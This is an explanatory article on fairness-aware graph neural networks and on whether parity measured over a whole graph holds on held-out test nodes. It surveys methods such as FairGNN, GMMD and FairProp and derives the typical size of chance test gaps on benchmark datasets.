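# Does fairness across a whole graph carry over to held-out test nodes?

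## What does it mean for a model to be fair on a graph, and on which nodes?

Fairness-aware graph learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to make accurate predictions about the members of a network while keeping outcomes similar across groups of people, such as women and men. A model might predict whether a bank client will repay a loan, or which field a social network user works in. Dong, Wang and colleagues note in *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (2024) that lenders use networks of client transactions to decide on loan applications, and that researchers have found racial disparities in the resulting rejection rates.

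Any measurement of fairness covers a particular set of people. A model may approve women and men at the same rate across a whole network and still favour men among those held out for testing. Whether fairness on one set implies fairness on the other depends on the fairness measure and the information used in training.

### Graphs, node features and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In the German Credit graph, which Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021) introduced in *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, each of the 1,000 nodes is a bank client, and an edge joins two clients whose credit accounts are similar. Each node has features, which are numbers that describe the client. Node classification is the task of predicting a label for each node from the features and the edges. Here the label is good or bad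 credit risk. Most work on fairness uses two labels and calls one of them positive, often the one that benefits the person.

Most modern graph neural networks do this by message passing. Each node starts with a vector of its own features, and every layer of the network replaces that vector with a new one in three steps. The layer first computes a message for each edge at the node, from the current vectors of the two nodes that the edge joins. It then aggregates the messages into a single vector, for instance by averaging them. Last, it combines the aggregate with the node's own previous vector. Agarwal and colleagues write the whole update for a node u at layer k as

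h_u(k) = UPD( h_u(k−1), AGG{ MSG(h_u(k−1), h_v(k−1)) : v is a neighbour of u } ).

Suppose three loan applicants each have a single feature, a credit score between 0 and 1. Anna scores 0.2, and she has edges to Britta, who scores 0.6, and Clara, who scores 0.7. If a layer averages each node's value with those of its neighbours, Anna's new value is (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.5. A bank that approves everyone at 0.5 or above would reject Anna on her own score but approve her on the new value. A second layer brings in the neighbours of Britta and Clara, and after r layers Anna's value depends on every node within r steps of her, as Lu explains in *Graph Representation Learning and Its Applications to Integer-valued Parameter Estimation* (2026).

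### Measuring fairness between two groups

The sensitive attribute is the feature that divides the nodes into the groups between which one measures fairness: gender, race, an age band. Write s for a node's group (0 or 1), y for its true label and ŷ for the model's prediction. Let p₀ = P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) be the share of group 0 that receives a positive prediction, and p₁ the same share for group 1. The statistical parity gap, also called the demographic parity gap, is

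statistical parity gap = |p₀ − p₁|.

Without the absolute value, this becomes a signed gap and shows which group the model favours. For more than two groups, *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) uses the largest difference between any two.

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison only among nodes whose true label is positive. With t₀ = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) and t₁ defined likewise for group 1,

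equal opportunity gap = |t₀ − t₁|.

In the loan example it compares creditworthy women with creditworthy men, and leaves out everyone who would have defaulted.

Some researchers prefer a ratio to a difference. The pRule divides the smaller positive rate by the larger:

pRule = min(p₀, p₁) / max(p₀, p₁).

The pRule runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the fairest value, and there is precedent for treating 80% or more as fair. *Prior Signal Editing for Graph Filter Posterior Fairness Constraints* (Krasanakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2021) shows how the pRule and the gap in approval rates can lead to different conclusions about fairness. Approval rates of 0.8 and 0.6 give a gap of 0.2, and rates of 0.4 and 0.3 give a gap of 0.1, yet the pRule is 75% in both cases. A model that approves few people can therefore have a small gap but a low pRule.

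The statistical parity gap and the pRule require only predictions and group membership, while the equal opportunity gap also requires true labels. For example, a bank can compare its approval rates for women and men on the day it decides, but it learns which applicants were creditworthy only years later and may never learn this about those it rejected.

None of these measures accounts for accuracy. Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, trained a fairness-aware model on a network of basketball players and tried several rules for choosing which training epoch to keep. One rule picked an epoch at which both gaps were exactly zero, but accuracy was 48% and the F1 score, which depends on correct positive predictions, was also zero. These results are consistent with a model that gives nobody a positive prediction.

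Message passing matters for these gaps because people tend to link to others like themselves. *Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2020) groups users by region in Pokec-z, a sample of the Slovak social network Pokec. About 95% of the edges join two users from the same region, so averaging over neighbours mostly means averaging within one's own group. Group information can therefore shape the predictions even when the developer deletes the sensitive attribute from the features, as *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) states explicitly. Dai and Wang compared an ordinary neural network, which uses only the features, with a standard message-passing network. With message passing, the statistical parity gap rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percentage points, and the equal opportunity gap from 2.2 to 9.1.

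The size of this effect varies a good deal between graphs. Qian and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own tuning and a single selection rule for all models. The parity gap rose from 2.8 to 4.8 points on Pokec-z and from 7.3 to 36.7 on German Credit, but fell from 4.0 to 2.0 on the basketball network. So message passing can widen a gap, but one has to measure its effect on each graph.

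### What a split leaves out

To test a model, researchers split the nodes into training, validation and test sets. They fit the model to the labels of the training nodes, use the validation nodes to choose settings, and keep the test nodes for the final measurement. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025), for example, puts 60% of the nodes in the training set and 20% in each of the other two.

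In a table of unrelated records, test rows are usually left out of training entirely. But on a graph, a researcher can withhold a test node's label, its sensitive attribute, or the node itself.

The label of a test node always stays out of training, but researchers can choose whether to use its sensitive attribute. Dai and Wang assumed that few people disclose this attribute, and pointed out that only 14% of teenage Facebook users made their complete profiles public. On Pokec-z they therefore gave their method 500 labels and 200 sensitive attributes, drew the two samples separately, and kept both apart from the validation and test nodes. Their method has to estimate the missing sensitive attributes. Kariotakis and Konar's method instead uses the sensitive attribute of every node in the graph. Some datasets are incomplete to begin with. The knowledge-graph benchmark includes nodes that lack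 a sensitive attribute, a label or both, and a node without a sensitive attribute cannot be included in any of the fairness measures.

The transductive and inductive settings differ in whether the test nodes are present during training. In the transductive setting, training and test nodes belong to one graph, and only the test nodes' labels are missing during training. Their features and edges are available and take part in message passing. If Britta is a test node, her score of 0.6 still goes into Anna's value while the model is learning from Anna's label. In the inductive setting, the test nodes, with their features and edges, are absent until training is over. They may join the old graph or form a new one. *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual construction, in which training runs on a subgraph containing only the training nodes and the edges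 between them. This removes every edge between a training node and a test node, so Anna's value during training no longer includes Britta's score.

The terms "transductive" and "inductive" don't specify whether the developer knows the test nodes' sensitive attribute, though this makes a large practical difference. In a transductive setting where every node's group is known, the developer can run the model on the test nodes at any point in training and compute their statistical parity gap, which requires no labels. A method can even reduce the gap on those nodes. The developer can't compute the equal opportunity gap on the test nodes, because it requires the labels that the split withholds. If the test nodes' groups are also missing, the developer can at best estimate their parity gap. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are unavailable during training, so the developer can't compute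 either gap on them.

### One model, three gaps

Every formula above has a value for any set of nodes that contains members of both groups. For a set A, let p₀(A) and p₁(A) be the positive rates of the two groups within A, so that

gap(A) = |p₀(A) − p₁(A)|.

The whole-graph gap covers every node, the training gap covers only the nodes whose labels were used to fit the model, and the test gap covers only the held-out nodes. Equal opportunity has the same three versions, but its rates count only nodes with a positive true label.

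These three numbers come from the same model and predictions, but they can differ widely. Consider 20 loan applicants, ten women and ten men, with 12 in the training set, eight in the test set and, for simplicity, no validation set.

| Nodes | Women approved | Men approved | Signed gap (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (12) | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | +0.33 |
| Test (8) | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | −0.50 |
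| Whole graph (20) | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 |

The model meets statistical parity exactly over the whole graph because it favours women among the training nodes and men among the test nodes, and the two biases cancel. The gap on the test nodes alone is 50 percentage points.

A training gap of zero doesn't guarantee a test gap of zero either. If the training predictions changed so that the model approved three of the six women and three of the six men, and the test predictions stayed the same, the training gap would be zero but the test gap would still be 0.50. The whole-graph gap would be 0.20, since the model would approve four women and six men in all. A claim that a model is fair therefore needs to specify the set of nodes.

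### The usual datasets

Six graphs recur throughout this literature. The counts and attributes below are those that Qian and colleagues list.

| Dataset | Nodes | What the nodes are | Sensitive attribute | Label to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | Bank clients | Gender | Good or bad credit risk |
| Bail (also Recidivism) | 18,876 | Defendants released on bail | Race | Bail or no bail |
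| Credit | 30,000 | Credit card users | Age | Default on payment |
| Pokec-z | 67,797 | Social network users | Region | Working field |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 | Social network users | Region | Working field |
| NBA | 403 | Basketball players | Nationality (US or not) | Salary above or below the median |

German, Bail and Credit began as ordinary tables, and their edges join people with similar features. The Pokec edges are friendships, and the NBA edges come from the players' relationships on Twitter.

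Papers sometimes use the same dataset name for different data. Some differences hardly matter, such as Dong and colleagues' count of 67,796 nodes in Pokec-z. However, Kariotakis and Konar use gender instead of region as the sensitive attribute on both Pokec graphs, and their Recidivism graph has 6,172 defendants, about a third of the usual number. They report a parity gap of 0.7 points on Pokec-z, while Qian and colleagues report 2.4 for Dai and Wang's method. We can't rank the methods by these figures, because the first compares women with men and the second compares two regions.

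### From the whole graph to the test nodes

A developer knows the group of every node in a graph, including the test nodes. The developer trains a model in the transductive setting, with a method that uses all the groups but only the training nodes' labels, and then reports fairness on the test nodes. The question is how large the test gap can still be if the whole-graph gap or the training gap is small.

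FairProp involves both sets of nodes. Kariotakis and Konar define their averages over a node drawn at random from the entire graph, and they equalise the two groups' average representations over all nodes. The classification loss covers only the training nodes, and the results list the parity gap next to test accuracy. Dai and Wang explicitly state that they evaluate both gaps on the test set. Applying a guarantee about averages over the whole graph to measurements on held-out nodes requires a further argument.

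The test gap can differ from the others for three reasons, the first of which is chance. Even a random split puts somewhat different people in each set, and the effect is large when groups are small. Dai and Wang test on half of the eligible NBA players, at most about 200 people. Roughly 53 of them belong to the smaller group, so one changed prediction in that group moves its positive rate by almost two percentage points.

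The second problem is fairness overfitting. Training adapts the model to particular nodes, so its fairness gap may be systematically smaller on those nodes than on others from the same source. The third problem is that the test nodes may come from another region, a later year or a separate graph, where the groups have different features and neighbours. A larger random test set reduces the first problem but not the other two.

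## How do methods make predictions fair across a whole graph?

Some methods for fair graph learning add a penalty to the training loss, some edit the graph before training, and others change message passing or the scores fed into it. Most of these methods need the sensitive attribute of every node, including the test nodes, and most reduce some difference between the groups across the whole graph.

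Methods usually minimise a substitute that is easier to optimise than the statistical parity gap of the final decisions. One example is the distance between the two groups' average representations, where a representation is the vector that the network computes for a node. A method can therefore bring its own measure to zero and still leave a gap in the decisions, even on the whole graph.

### Penalties in the training loss

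FairGNN, which Dai and Wang introduced in 2020, trains a second network, the adversary, to predict each node's group from its representation. The main network learns to predict the labels while making the adversary's predictions less accurate. If the best possible adversary could do no better than chance, the representations would have the same distribution in both groups, and any decision rule built on them would approve both groups at the same rate. But training two networks against each other is often unstable and may never reach that point.

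FairGNN also penalises the covariance between group and prediction. Suppose that a share π of the nodes belongs to group 1, and let p₀ and p₁ here be the groups' average predicted probabilities. Then

covariance = π(1 − π)(p₁ − p₀).

The covariance is zero exactly when the two averages are equal. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 for two equal groups but 0.09 when one group makes up a tenth of the nodes, so the same difference leads to a much smaller penalty when one group is small.

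FairGNN needs the true sensitive attribute for only some nodes, because another network estimates it for the rest. Both penalties can then cover the whole graph. However, they compare estimated groups, so a small penalty doesn't guarantee a small gap between the true groups.

In *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2023) compared FairGNN with an ordinary graph network. FairGNN reduced the parity gap from 35.2 to 3.5 percentage points on German Credit, but only from 12.9 to 12.6 on Credit and from 7.4 to 6.9 on Bail.

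### Editing the graph before training

EDITS (2022) changes the node features and edges so that they carry less information about the groups. Any graph network can then train on the edited graph. The method needs group membership to find the bias in the graph, and it reduces differences between groups in the input data rather than in the predictions.

Kariotakis and Konar object that this kind of editing ignores the prediction task. The same edge can carry useful information about a person's label and unwanted information about their group, so removing it affects both. A fairer input graph also doesn't put a limit on the parity gap of a model trained on it.

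Results for EDITS are also mixed. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, it reduced the gap to 4.1 points on German Credit and 10.9 on Credit. On the smaller Recidivism graph that Kariotakis and Konar use, the gap was 19.1 points with EDITS and 18.4 for a network without any fairness method.

### Fairness terms inside message passing

Several later methods start from APPNP, a graph network that separates prediction from propagation. A small neural network first turns each node's own features into a starting vector, without using any edges. Propagation then repeats the update

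H(t+1) = (1 − γ) S H(t) + γ H(0).

Here H(t) is a table with one row per node, and H(0) contains the starting vectors. Multiplying by S combines each node's row with its neighbours' rows, using weights that depend on how many edges each node has. The number γ is the weight given to the starting vector in every round. With γ = 0.1, the neighbourhood gets the remaining 0.9.

Each of these rounds is also one step of gradient descent towards vectors that stay close to the starting vectors and differ little between neighbours. Adding a fairness term to this optimisation problem gives a new update rule that reduces unfairness during propagation.

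Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *FMP*, arguing that aggregation accumulates bias from the graph's edges. Their fairness term penalises the difference between the groups' predicted probabilities. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (2023), the later version of the work, explains that each layer aggregates first and then corrects for bias, so the training loss needs no fairness penalty. The correction uses the sensitive attributes directly.

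FMP discourages a difference between the groups but doesn't force it to zero. Kariotakis and Konar also point out that FMP's optimisation problem is not convex, so the layers may not approach the best solution. In their experiments, FMP had a parity gap of 1.7 points on Pokec-n, compared with 6.6 for plain APPNP, but both had a gap of 3.5 on Credit.

GMMD, the method of Zhu and colleagues, compares the full distributions of the two groups' representations. It uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Let k(i, j) be the similarity of the representations of nodes i and j, which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

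MMD = average k within group 0 + average k within group 1 − 2 × average k between the groups.

The averages cover all pairs of nodes in the graph. With the similarity function that GMMD uses, MMD is zero only if both groups have the same distribution of representations. In that case, every cut-off gives both groups the same approval rate over the whole graph.

The resulting update adds to each node's representation those of nodes from the other group and subtracts those of nodes from its own group, with more weight on similar nodes. This pulls the two groups' representations together. Comparing all pairs of nodes is slow on a large graph, so each training epoch uses a random sample with the same number of nodes from each group.

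GMMD does not bring MMD to zero, because the fairness term competes with the smoothness of the representations. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for a model with two layers:

difference in average predicted probability ≤ (L/2) ‖W‖ (D + C‖Δ‖).

D is the distance between the two groups' average representations, W contains the weights of the output layer, and L is a constant below 1. Δ measures how far the original features stray from their averages, and C is always greater than 10. The inequality doesn't support Zhu and colleagues' claim that minimising D is equivalent to minimising the parity gap, because the term C‖Δ‖ remains when D is zero and can keep the bound large.

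GMMD's measured parity gaps are much more encouraging, averaging 2.1 points on German Credit, 1.6 on Credit and 2.8 on Bail over five runs. When Zhu and colleagues instead used MMD as an ordinary penalty on the network's output, the gap on Bail was 7.3 points, almost the same as with no fairness method. At least on Bail, making the correction inside message passing made a large difference.

### How FairProp equalises the group means

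FairProp, the method of Kariotakis and Konar, replaces the fairness penalty with an exact constraint. After every round of APPNP propagation, it shifts the nodes so that all groups have the same average representation. For a node v in group k, the shift is

new h_v = h_v + h̄ − h̄_k,

where h̄ is the average over all nodes and h̄_k is the average over group k.

Suppose the representation is a single number. Three women have values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and two men have 0.7 and 0.9. The women's average is 0.4, the men's is 0.8, and the average of all five is 0.56. FairProp adds 0.16 to each woman's value, which gives 0.36, 0.56 and 0.76, and subtracts 0.24 from each man's, which gives 0.46 and 0.66. Both groups now average 0.56, and the order within each group is unchanged.

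The correction moves the smaller group further than the larger one. In a simulated graph with 40 nodes in one group and 240 in the other, a single shift moves the minority six times as far. Kariotakis and Konar argue that this is unfair because the minority bears most of the burden of the correction.

One reason to shift after every round of propagation, instead of once at the end, is that the total correction then depends on a node's position in the graph. A single final shift would also equalise the group means, but it would move every node in a group by the same amount. In the simulation, nodes with many neighbours in the other group moved less than nodes deep inside their own. The repeated procedure converges to the smoothest set of representations with equal group means, and the last shift makes the means equal even if the procedure stops early.

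FairProp uses the sensitive attribute of every node, so test nodes contribute to the group averages and therefore affect the shifts that training nodes receive.

A tolerance δ can also loosen the constraint by letting the group means differ slightly in each feature. Classification accuracy changed little as δ increased. Fairness also hardly changed until δ reached about 0.01, after which the parity gap grew noticeably.

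### What equal means guarantee

If a model's output is linear, two groups with the same average representation also have the same average output. The model computes Wh_v + b for each node v, so a group's average output is W times its average representation, plus b. Kariotakis and Konar use this result for node regression, where the output is a number such as a credit score.

Classification adds a non-linear step, the softmax function, which turns the model's outputs into probabilities. Let f(v) be the vector of class probabilities for node v. Proposition 2 of the FairProp paper states that, for any two groups k and l,

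‖E[f(v) | group k] − E[f(v) | group l]‖ ≤ L ( ‖W‖ δ + 2 max √tr(W C Wᵀ) ).

Here δ is the largest distance between two groups' mean representations, and C is the covariance of the representations within a group. The square root measures how widely a group's outputs scatter around their average, and the maximum is the value for the group with the widest scatter. L, which equals 1/2, limits how quickly the softmax can change.

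The proof goes from one group's average prediction to the other's in three steps:

1. It replaces the average prediction of group k with the prediction for a hypothetical node at the group's mean. The error depends on the scatter within group k, because the average of a curved function generally differs from the function's value at the average.
2. It moves from the mean of group k to the mean of group l, which changes the prediction by at most L‖W‖δ.
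3. It returns from the hypothetical node of group l to that group's average prediction, with an error that depends on the scatter within group l.

FairProp sets δ to zero, which removes the error in the second step but not in the other two. With two classes, the difference between groups in the average probability of a positive prediction is at most the right-hand side divided by √2. If the scatter term is 0.5 in both groups, the bound is still about 35 percentage points.

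The expectations, means and covariances in this result are calculated over every node of the graph, so the proposition doesn't limit the difference between the groups within the test set.

It also concerns average probabilities, not decisions. Suppose four women have predicted probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, while four men have 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Both groups average 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.5, three women and one man are approved, so the parity gap is 50 percentage points even though the average probabilities are equal. This can happen on the whole graph, without any split into training and test nodes.

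Kariotakis and Konar recognise that equal means are not enough. Two groups can have the same mean but different spreads, and a classifier can then still tell many of their members apart. FairProp therefore has an optional penalty on the spread within each group. When they tried this penalty on link prediction (predicting which pairs of nodes share an edge), the gap fell to zero only after the model had lost most of its predictive power. Their main classification results use the shift alone.

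### FairProp's classification results

The table shows averages over 20 runs for plain APPNP and for APPNP with the FairProp shift. Accuracies are percentages, and parity gaps are in percentage points.

| Graph | Accuracy, APPNP | Accuracy, FairProp | Parity gap, APPNP | Parity gap, FairProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 80.9 | 80.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Recidivism | 67.1 | 66.8 | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| Pokec-z | 67.6 | 67.2 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
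| Pokec-n | 67.7 | 67.3 | 6.6 | 0.2 |

FairProp removed at least four fifths of the gap on every graph and lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. No other method in the comparison had a smaller gap on any of the four graphs, though one tied with it on Credit. Some were more accurate. On Pokec-z, FairGAT, which gives less weight to edges that contribute to the disparity, reached 69.4% accuracy with a gap of 2.0 points.

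The remaining 3.5-point gap on Recidivism could occur even if the group means were exactly equal, because it compares final decisions, after the cut-off is applied. The choice of nodes may also explain part of the gap. Kariotakis and Konar don't specify which nodes the gaps cover, so their results don't show how much comes from the cut-off and how much from a difference between the test nodes and the whole graph.

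Both the theory and the results concern statistical parity, and Kariotakis and Konar leave equal opportunity to future work. A similar constraint for equal opportunity would require the average representation of each group's truly positive nodes, which depends on the withheld test labels.

### Editing the scores that enter a graph filter

An older method offers clearer evidence on test nodes. In 2021, Krasanakis and colleagues studied graph filters, which spread scores through a network without training a neural network. A filter starts with a prior score for each node, usually 1 for nodes with a known positive label and 0 for the rest. It then computes

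r = h₀q + h₁Wq + h₂W²q + …,

where q contains the prior scores, r contains the final scores, and each multiplication by W passes the scores one step along the edges. In personalised PageRank, the weights hₙ shrink by a constant factor a with each step. APPNP uses the same filter, with a = 1 − γ, but applies it to the output of a neural network.

The simplest way to make r fair is to change the final scores directly. Krasanakis and colleagues change the prior scores instead and run the filter again, so that the new scores still follow the structure of the graph. They first compute how far each node's original final score lies from its prior score:

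d_v = | r_v / max(r) − q_v |.

The edited prior for a node in group g is then

new q_v = a₀ q_v + a_g exp(−b_g d_v) + (1 − a_g) exp(b_g d_v).

The first term keeps part of the original prior. The other two raise or lower the score according to d_v, with separate settings for each group. The edit has five parameters (a₀, and one a and one b per group), regardless of the graph's size.

A search procedure chooses the parameters. It varies one at a time, runs the filter for each candidate value and gradually narrows the range. The aim is to minimise

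KL(new scores, original scores) − w × min(pRule, target).

The KL divergence measures how much the distribution of scores has changed. The pRule here is the smaller of the two groups' average scores divided by the larger, with both averages taken over all nodes of the graph. One version of the method sets the target to 1 to make the scores as fair as possible. Another sets it to 0.8 and gives the pRule ten times as much weight, which pushes the pRule strongly toward 0.8 but no further.

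Krasanakis and colleagues prove that an edit with few parameters can reach a local optimum if it follows the direction of improvement closely enough. For personalised PageRank with a = 0.85, a relative error below about 8% is small enough. But they can't check this condition for their own formula, so the evidence that the method reaches its target is experimental.

The experiments cover 12 graphs, from a Facebook network of 170 people to a co-authorship network of almost a million researchers. The others include networks of citations, of products that customers buy together and of calls between pieces of software. Krasanakis and colleagues randomly chose 10%, then 20%, then 30% of the nodes for training, tested on the rest each time and averaged the three results. They did this for each of eight filters.

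The methods used the sensitive attributes of all nodes, but both performance measures, the pRule and AUC, cover only the test nodes. The pRule is again computed from average scores, and AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive node scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Whether using the test nodes' attributes counts as leakage is a separate question, but the design tests whether fairness over all nodes extends to held-out ones.

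The table gives averages for the four filters without further processing of the scores.

| Method | Test AUC | Test pRule | Share of experiments with pRule of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.76 | 0.52 | 21% |
| Rescaling each group's final scores | 0.73 | 0.68 | 33% |
| Editing priors, maximum fairness | 0.69 | 0.92 | 88% |
| Editing priors, 80% target | 0.72 | 0.86 | 90% |

With the 80% target, editing the priors raised the average test pRule from 0.52 to 0.86 and lowered the average AUC by 0.04. AUC fell much more on the Twitter graph, from 0.97 to 0.68 with one of the PageRank filters, as the pRule rose from 0.13 to 0.83. In that graph, the sensitive attribute is political opinion and the label is its exact opposite, so perfect predictions would have a pRule of zero. On the co-authorship graph DBLP, the pRule of the edited scores stayed below 80% with both PageRank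 filters, possibly because the search missed its target on the whole graph or because the fairness it achieved there didn't extend to the test nodes.

The rescaling baseline multiplies each group's final scores by its own constant, chosen so that the two groups have equal average scores over the whole graph. Its whole-graph pRule is therefore exactly 1. Its pRule on the test nodes averaged 0.68, and all of the shortfall comes from measuring pRule on a different set of nodes.

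The shortfall depended strongly on the filter. Across the 12 graphs, the baseline's average test pRule was 0.92 with the PageRank filter that spreads scores furthest (a = 0.99), 0.77 with a = 0.85, and 0.46 with the more local of two heat-diffusion filters. A likely reason is that training nodes with positive labels start with a score of 1 and keep part of it. In eight of the graphs, all positive nodes belong to the same group, so the high scores of its training nodes raise that group's average over the whole graph but not over the test nodes. When scores spread further, the training nodes' scores are closer to those of other nodes.

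Rescaling can even make the test nodes less fair than they were without correction. On the 170-person Facebook graph, with the more local heat filter, the test pRule fell from 0.98 for the original scores to 0.38 after rescaling equalised the whole graph. Positive labels are spread almost evenly between the two groups in this network, so the explanation for the other eight graphs doesn't apply. But with so few people, a random draw may have put most of the positive training nodes in one group.

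## If the gap is zero over all nodes, how large can it be on the test nodes?

Suppose a model gives the following scores to eight people, four in each of two groups.

| Group | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Both groups average 0.5, so the whole-graph gap in average score is zero. If the test set is the first two people in each group, group A averages 0.8 and group B averages 0.45, a signed gap (A minus B) of +0.35. Among the other four people, the averages are 0.2 for A and 0.55 for B, a signed gap of −0.35.

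We can find how large such gaps get by chance alone by treating the model's outputs as fixed and the test set as a random sample of nodes, drawn without replacement. Any difference between the test gap and the whole-graph gap then comes from which nodes were drawn, not from training.

### The test gap and the gap on the remaining nodes

The two gaps of +0.35 and −0.35 cancel for a simple reason. If a share f of group A is in the test set, then

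average of A = f × (test average of A) + (1 − f) × (average of A on the remaining nodes).

The same holds for group B. If f is the same for both groups, subtracting one equation from the other gives

whole-graph gap = f × (test gap) + (1 − f) × (gap on the remaining nodes),

where all three gaps are signed. When the whole-graph gap is zero,

test gap = −((1 − f) / f) × (gap on the remaining nodes).

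If half of the nodes are in the test set, the gap on the test nodes is equal and opposite to the gap on the remaining nodes. If a quarter are in the test set, the test gap is three times as large as the other gap and still opposite. For example, a bias of two points towards women on the remaining nodes would mean a bias of six points towards men on the test nodes.

The identity requires the test set to contain the same share f of each group. If the shares differ a lot, a model can favour one group in both the test set and the rest of the graph and still have no gap overall. Suppose a test set contains 20% of the women and 80% of the men. The model approves 60% of the women and 40% of the men in the test set, and 30% of the women and 20% of the men outside it. Over the whole graph, it approves 36% of each group. A random split of a large graph gives nearly equal shares, so this matters mainly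 for small groups and for splits that aren't random.

The identity also limits how large the test gap can be. The gap in approval rates on the remaining nodes is at most 1, so the test gap is at most (1 − f)/f. This limit is about 11 percentage points when the test set contains 90% of the nodes, but it is not useful when the test set contains half of them or fewer.

In German Credit, the test gap could in principle reach 100 points even with a whole-graph gap of zero. The counts that Qian and colleagues list add up to 690 clients in one gender group and 310 in the other. If a model approves 70% of each group, the whole-graph gap is zero and 93 people in the smaller group are rejected. A test set of 250 could then contain 172 approved clients from the larger group and 78 rejected clients from the smaller one. A random draw will practically never produce that test set, so the typical gap is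 more useful to know than the maximum.

### The typical size of a chance gap

Take one group with n nodes, of which m = fn are in the test set. Let dᵢ be the difference between node i's output and the group's average, so that the dᵢ add up to zero. The variance of the group's test average follows in four steps:

1. Each node has a probability f of entering the test set. An indicator that is 1 if the node enters and 0 otherwise has variance f(1 − f).
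2. Since the number of test nodes is fixed, one node's entry makes every other node's entry slightly less likely. The covariance between two indicators is −f(1 − f)/(n − 1).
3. The error of the test average is the sum of dᵢ over the test nodes, divided by m. Its variance combines the variances from step 1 with the covariances from step 2. Because the dᵢ add up to zero, the products dᵢdⱼ over all ordered pairs of different nodes add up to −Σdᵢ².
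4. The total is f(1 − f)/m² × Σdᵢ² × n/(n − 1). Writing S² = Σdᵢ²/(n − 1) for the variance of the group's outputs, and using m = fn, this simplifies to (1 − f)S²/m.

If the researcher samples each group separately, the errors of the two averages are independent and their variances add:

variance of the test gap = (1 − f) × (S_A²/m_A + S_B²/m_B).

The factor 1 − f accounts for sampling from a finite graph. As the test set grows to include every node, the variance falls to zero and the test gap becomes the whole-graph gap. The smaller group usually contributes most of the variance because its m is smaller.

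When the whole-graph gap is zero and the samples aren't tiny, the test gap roughly follows a normal distribution with mean zero. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation, so we should expect an absolute test gap of about 0.8 standard deviations.

We can check this by hand with the eight scores. There are 36 ways to choose two people from each group. Over all 36, the signed gap averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.187, which matches the formula. The absolute gap averages 0.144, or 0.77 standard deviations, and is exactly zero in only four of the 36 cases.

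Message passing makes the outputs of neighbouring nodes similar, but the derivation doesn't require them to be independent, because the outputs are fixed and only the draw of test nodes is random. The derivation does assume that nodes are drawn one at a time. If a test set consisted of whole neighbourhoods, many similar outputs would enter together and the gap would usually vary more.

The less realistic assumption is that the outputs don't depend on the split. Researchers normally split the nodes before training, so a node's output may depend on whether its label was available. In the graph-filter experiments of Krasanakis and colleagues, for example, training nodes with positive labels start with a score of 1, so the test nodes' scores aren't a random sample of all the scores. The formula covers only the part of the test gap that would remain if training treated every node alike.

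### German Credit, larger graphs and equal opportunity

For yes-or-no decisions, a group's variance S² is very close to p(1 − p), where p is its positive rate. Suppose a model approves exactly 70% of both groups on German Credit, and a random 250 of the 1,000 clients form the test set, about 172 from the larger group and 78 from the smaller. Then

variance = 0.75 × (0.21/172 + 0.21/78) = 0.0029,

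so the standard deviation is 5.4 percentage points and the expected absolute gap is 4.3. About one random test set in 20 would have a gap above 10.6 points, even though the model satisfies statistical parity exactly over the whole graph.

Equal opportunity counts only nodes with positive true labels. German Credit has 499 of these nodes in the larger group and 201 in the smaller, and a quarter of them is about 125 and 50 people. If the model approves 70% of the creditworthy clients in each group, the gap's standard deviation rises to 6.6 points and its expected absolute value to 5.3. At 90% approval, the expected absolute gap would be smaller, about 3.5 points, because rates near 0 or 1 vary less from sample to sample.

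The next table repeats the calculation for other graphs, with a positive rate of 0.7 and a whole-graph gap of zero in every row. The test set is half of the players in the NBA row, following Dai and Wang's design, and a quarter of the nodes in the other rows. For comparison, the Pokec-sized graph has 67,797 nodes but the same group and label proportions as German Credit.

| Graph and measure | Test nodes counted in each group | Standard deviation (points) | Expected absolute gap (points) |
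|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, parity | 172 and 78 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| German Credit, equal opportunity | 125 and 50 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| NBA, parity | 147 and 53 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Credit, parity | 6,829 and 671 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Pokec-sized, parity | 11,695 and 5,254 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Pokec-sized, equal opportunity | 8,458 and 3,407 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The Pokec-sized graph has 68 times as many nodes as German Credit, so its chance gaps are smaller by a factor of about eight (√68). Credit has almost half as many nodes as the Pokec graphs, but its expected gap is more than twice as large because only 9% of its clients belong to the smaller age group.

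Qian and colleagues report a parity gap of 36.7 points on German Credit for a standard message-passing network. That is more than six standard deviations for a test set of 250, whatever the positive rate, so chance can't explain it. On the NBA graph, they report 2.03 points for the same kind of network and 1.85 for FairGNN. Both gaps are smaller than the 4.1 points expected by chance under Dai and Wang's split, and the 0.18-point difference between them is almost no evidence of which method is fairer.

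A reported gap can also be small because the model makes nearly the same decision for everyone. On German Credit, Qian and colleagues report an average parity gap of 1.8 points for FairGNN, well below the 4.3 in the table. The gap is probably small because FairGNN rejects very few people. Its accuracy is 69.8% and its F1 score is 82.1%, close to the roughly 70% and 82.4% that a model would get by approving every client. If FairGNN approves 96% of both groups, the expected chance gap on a random quarter of the nodes falls to 1.9 points.

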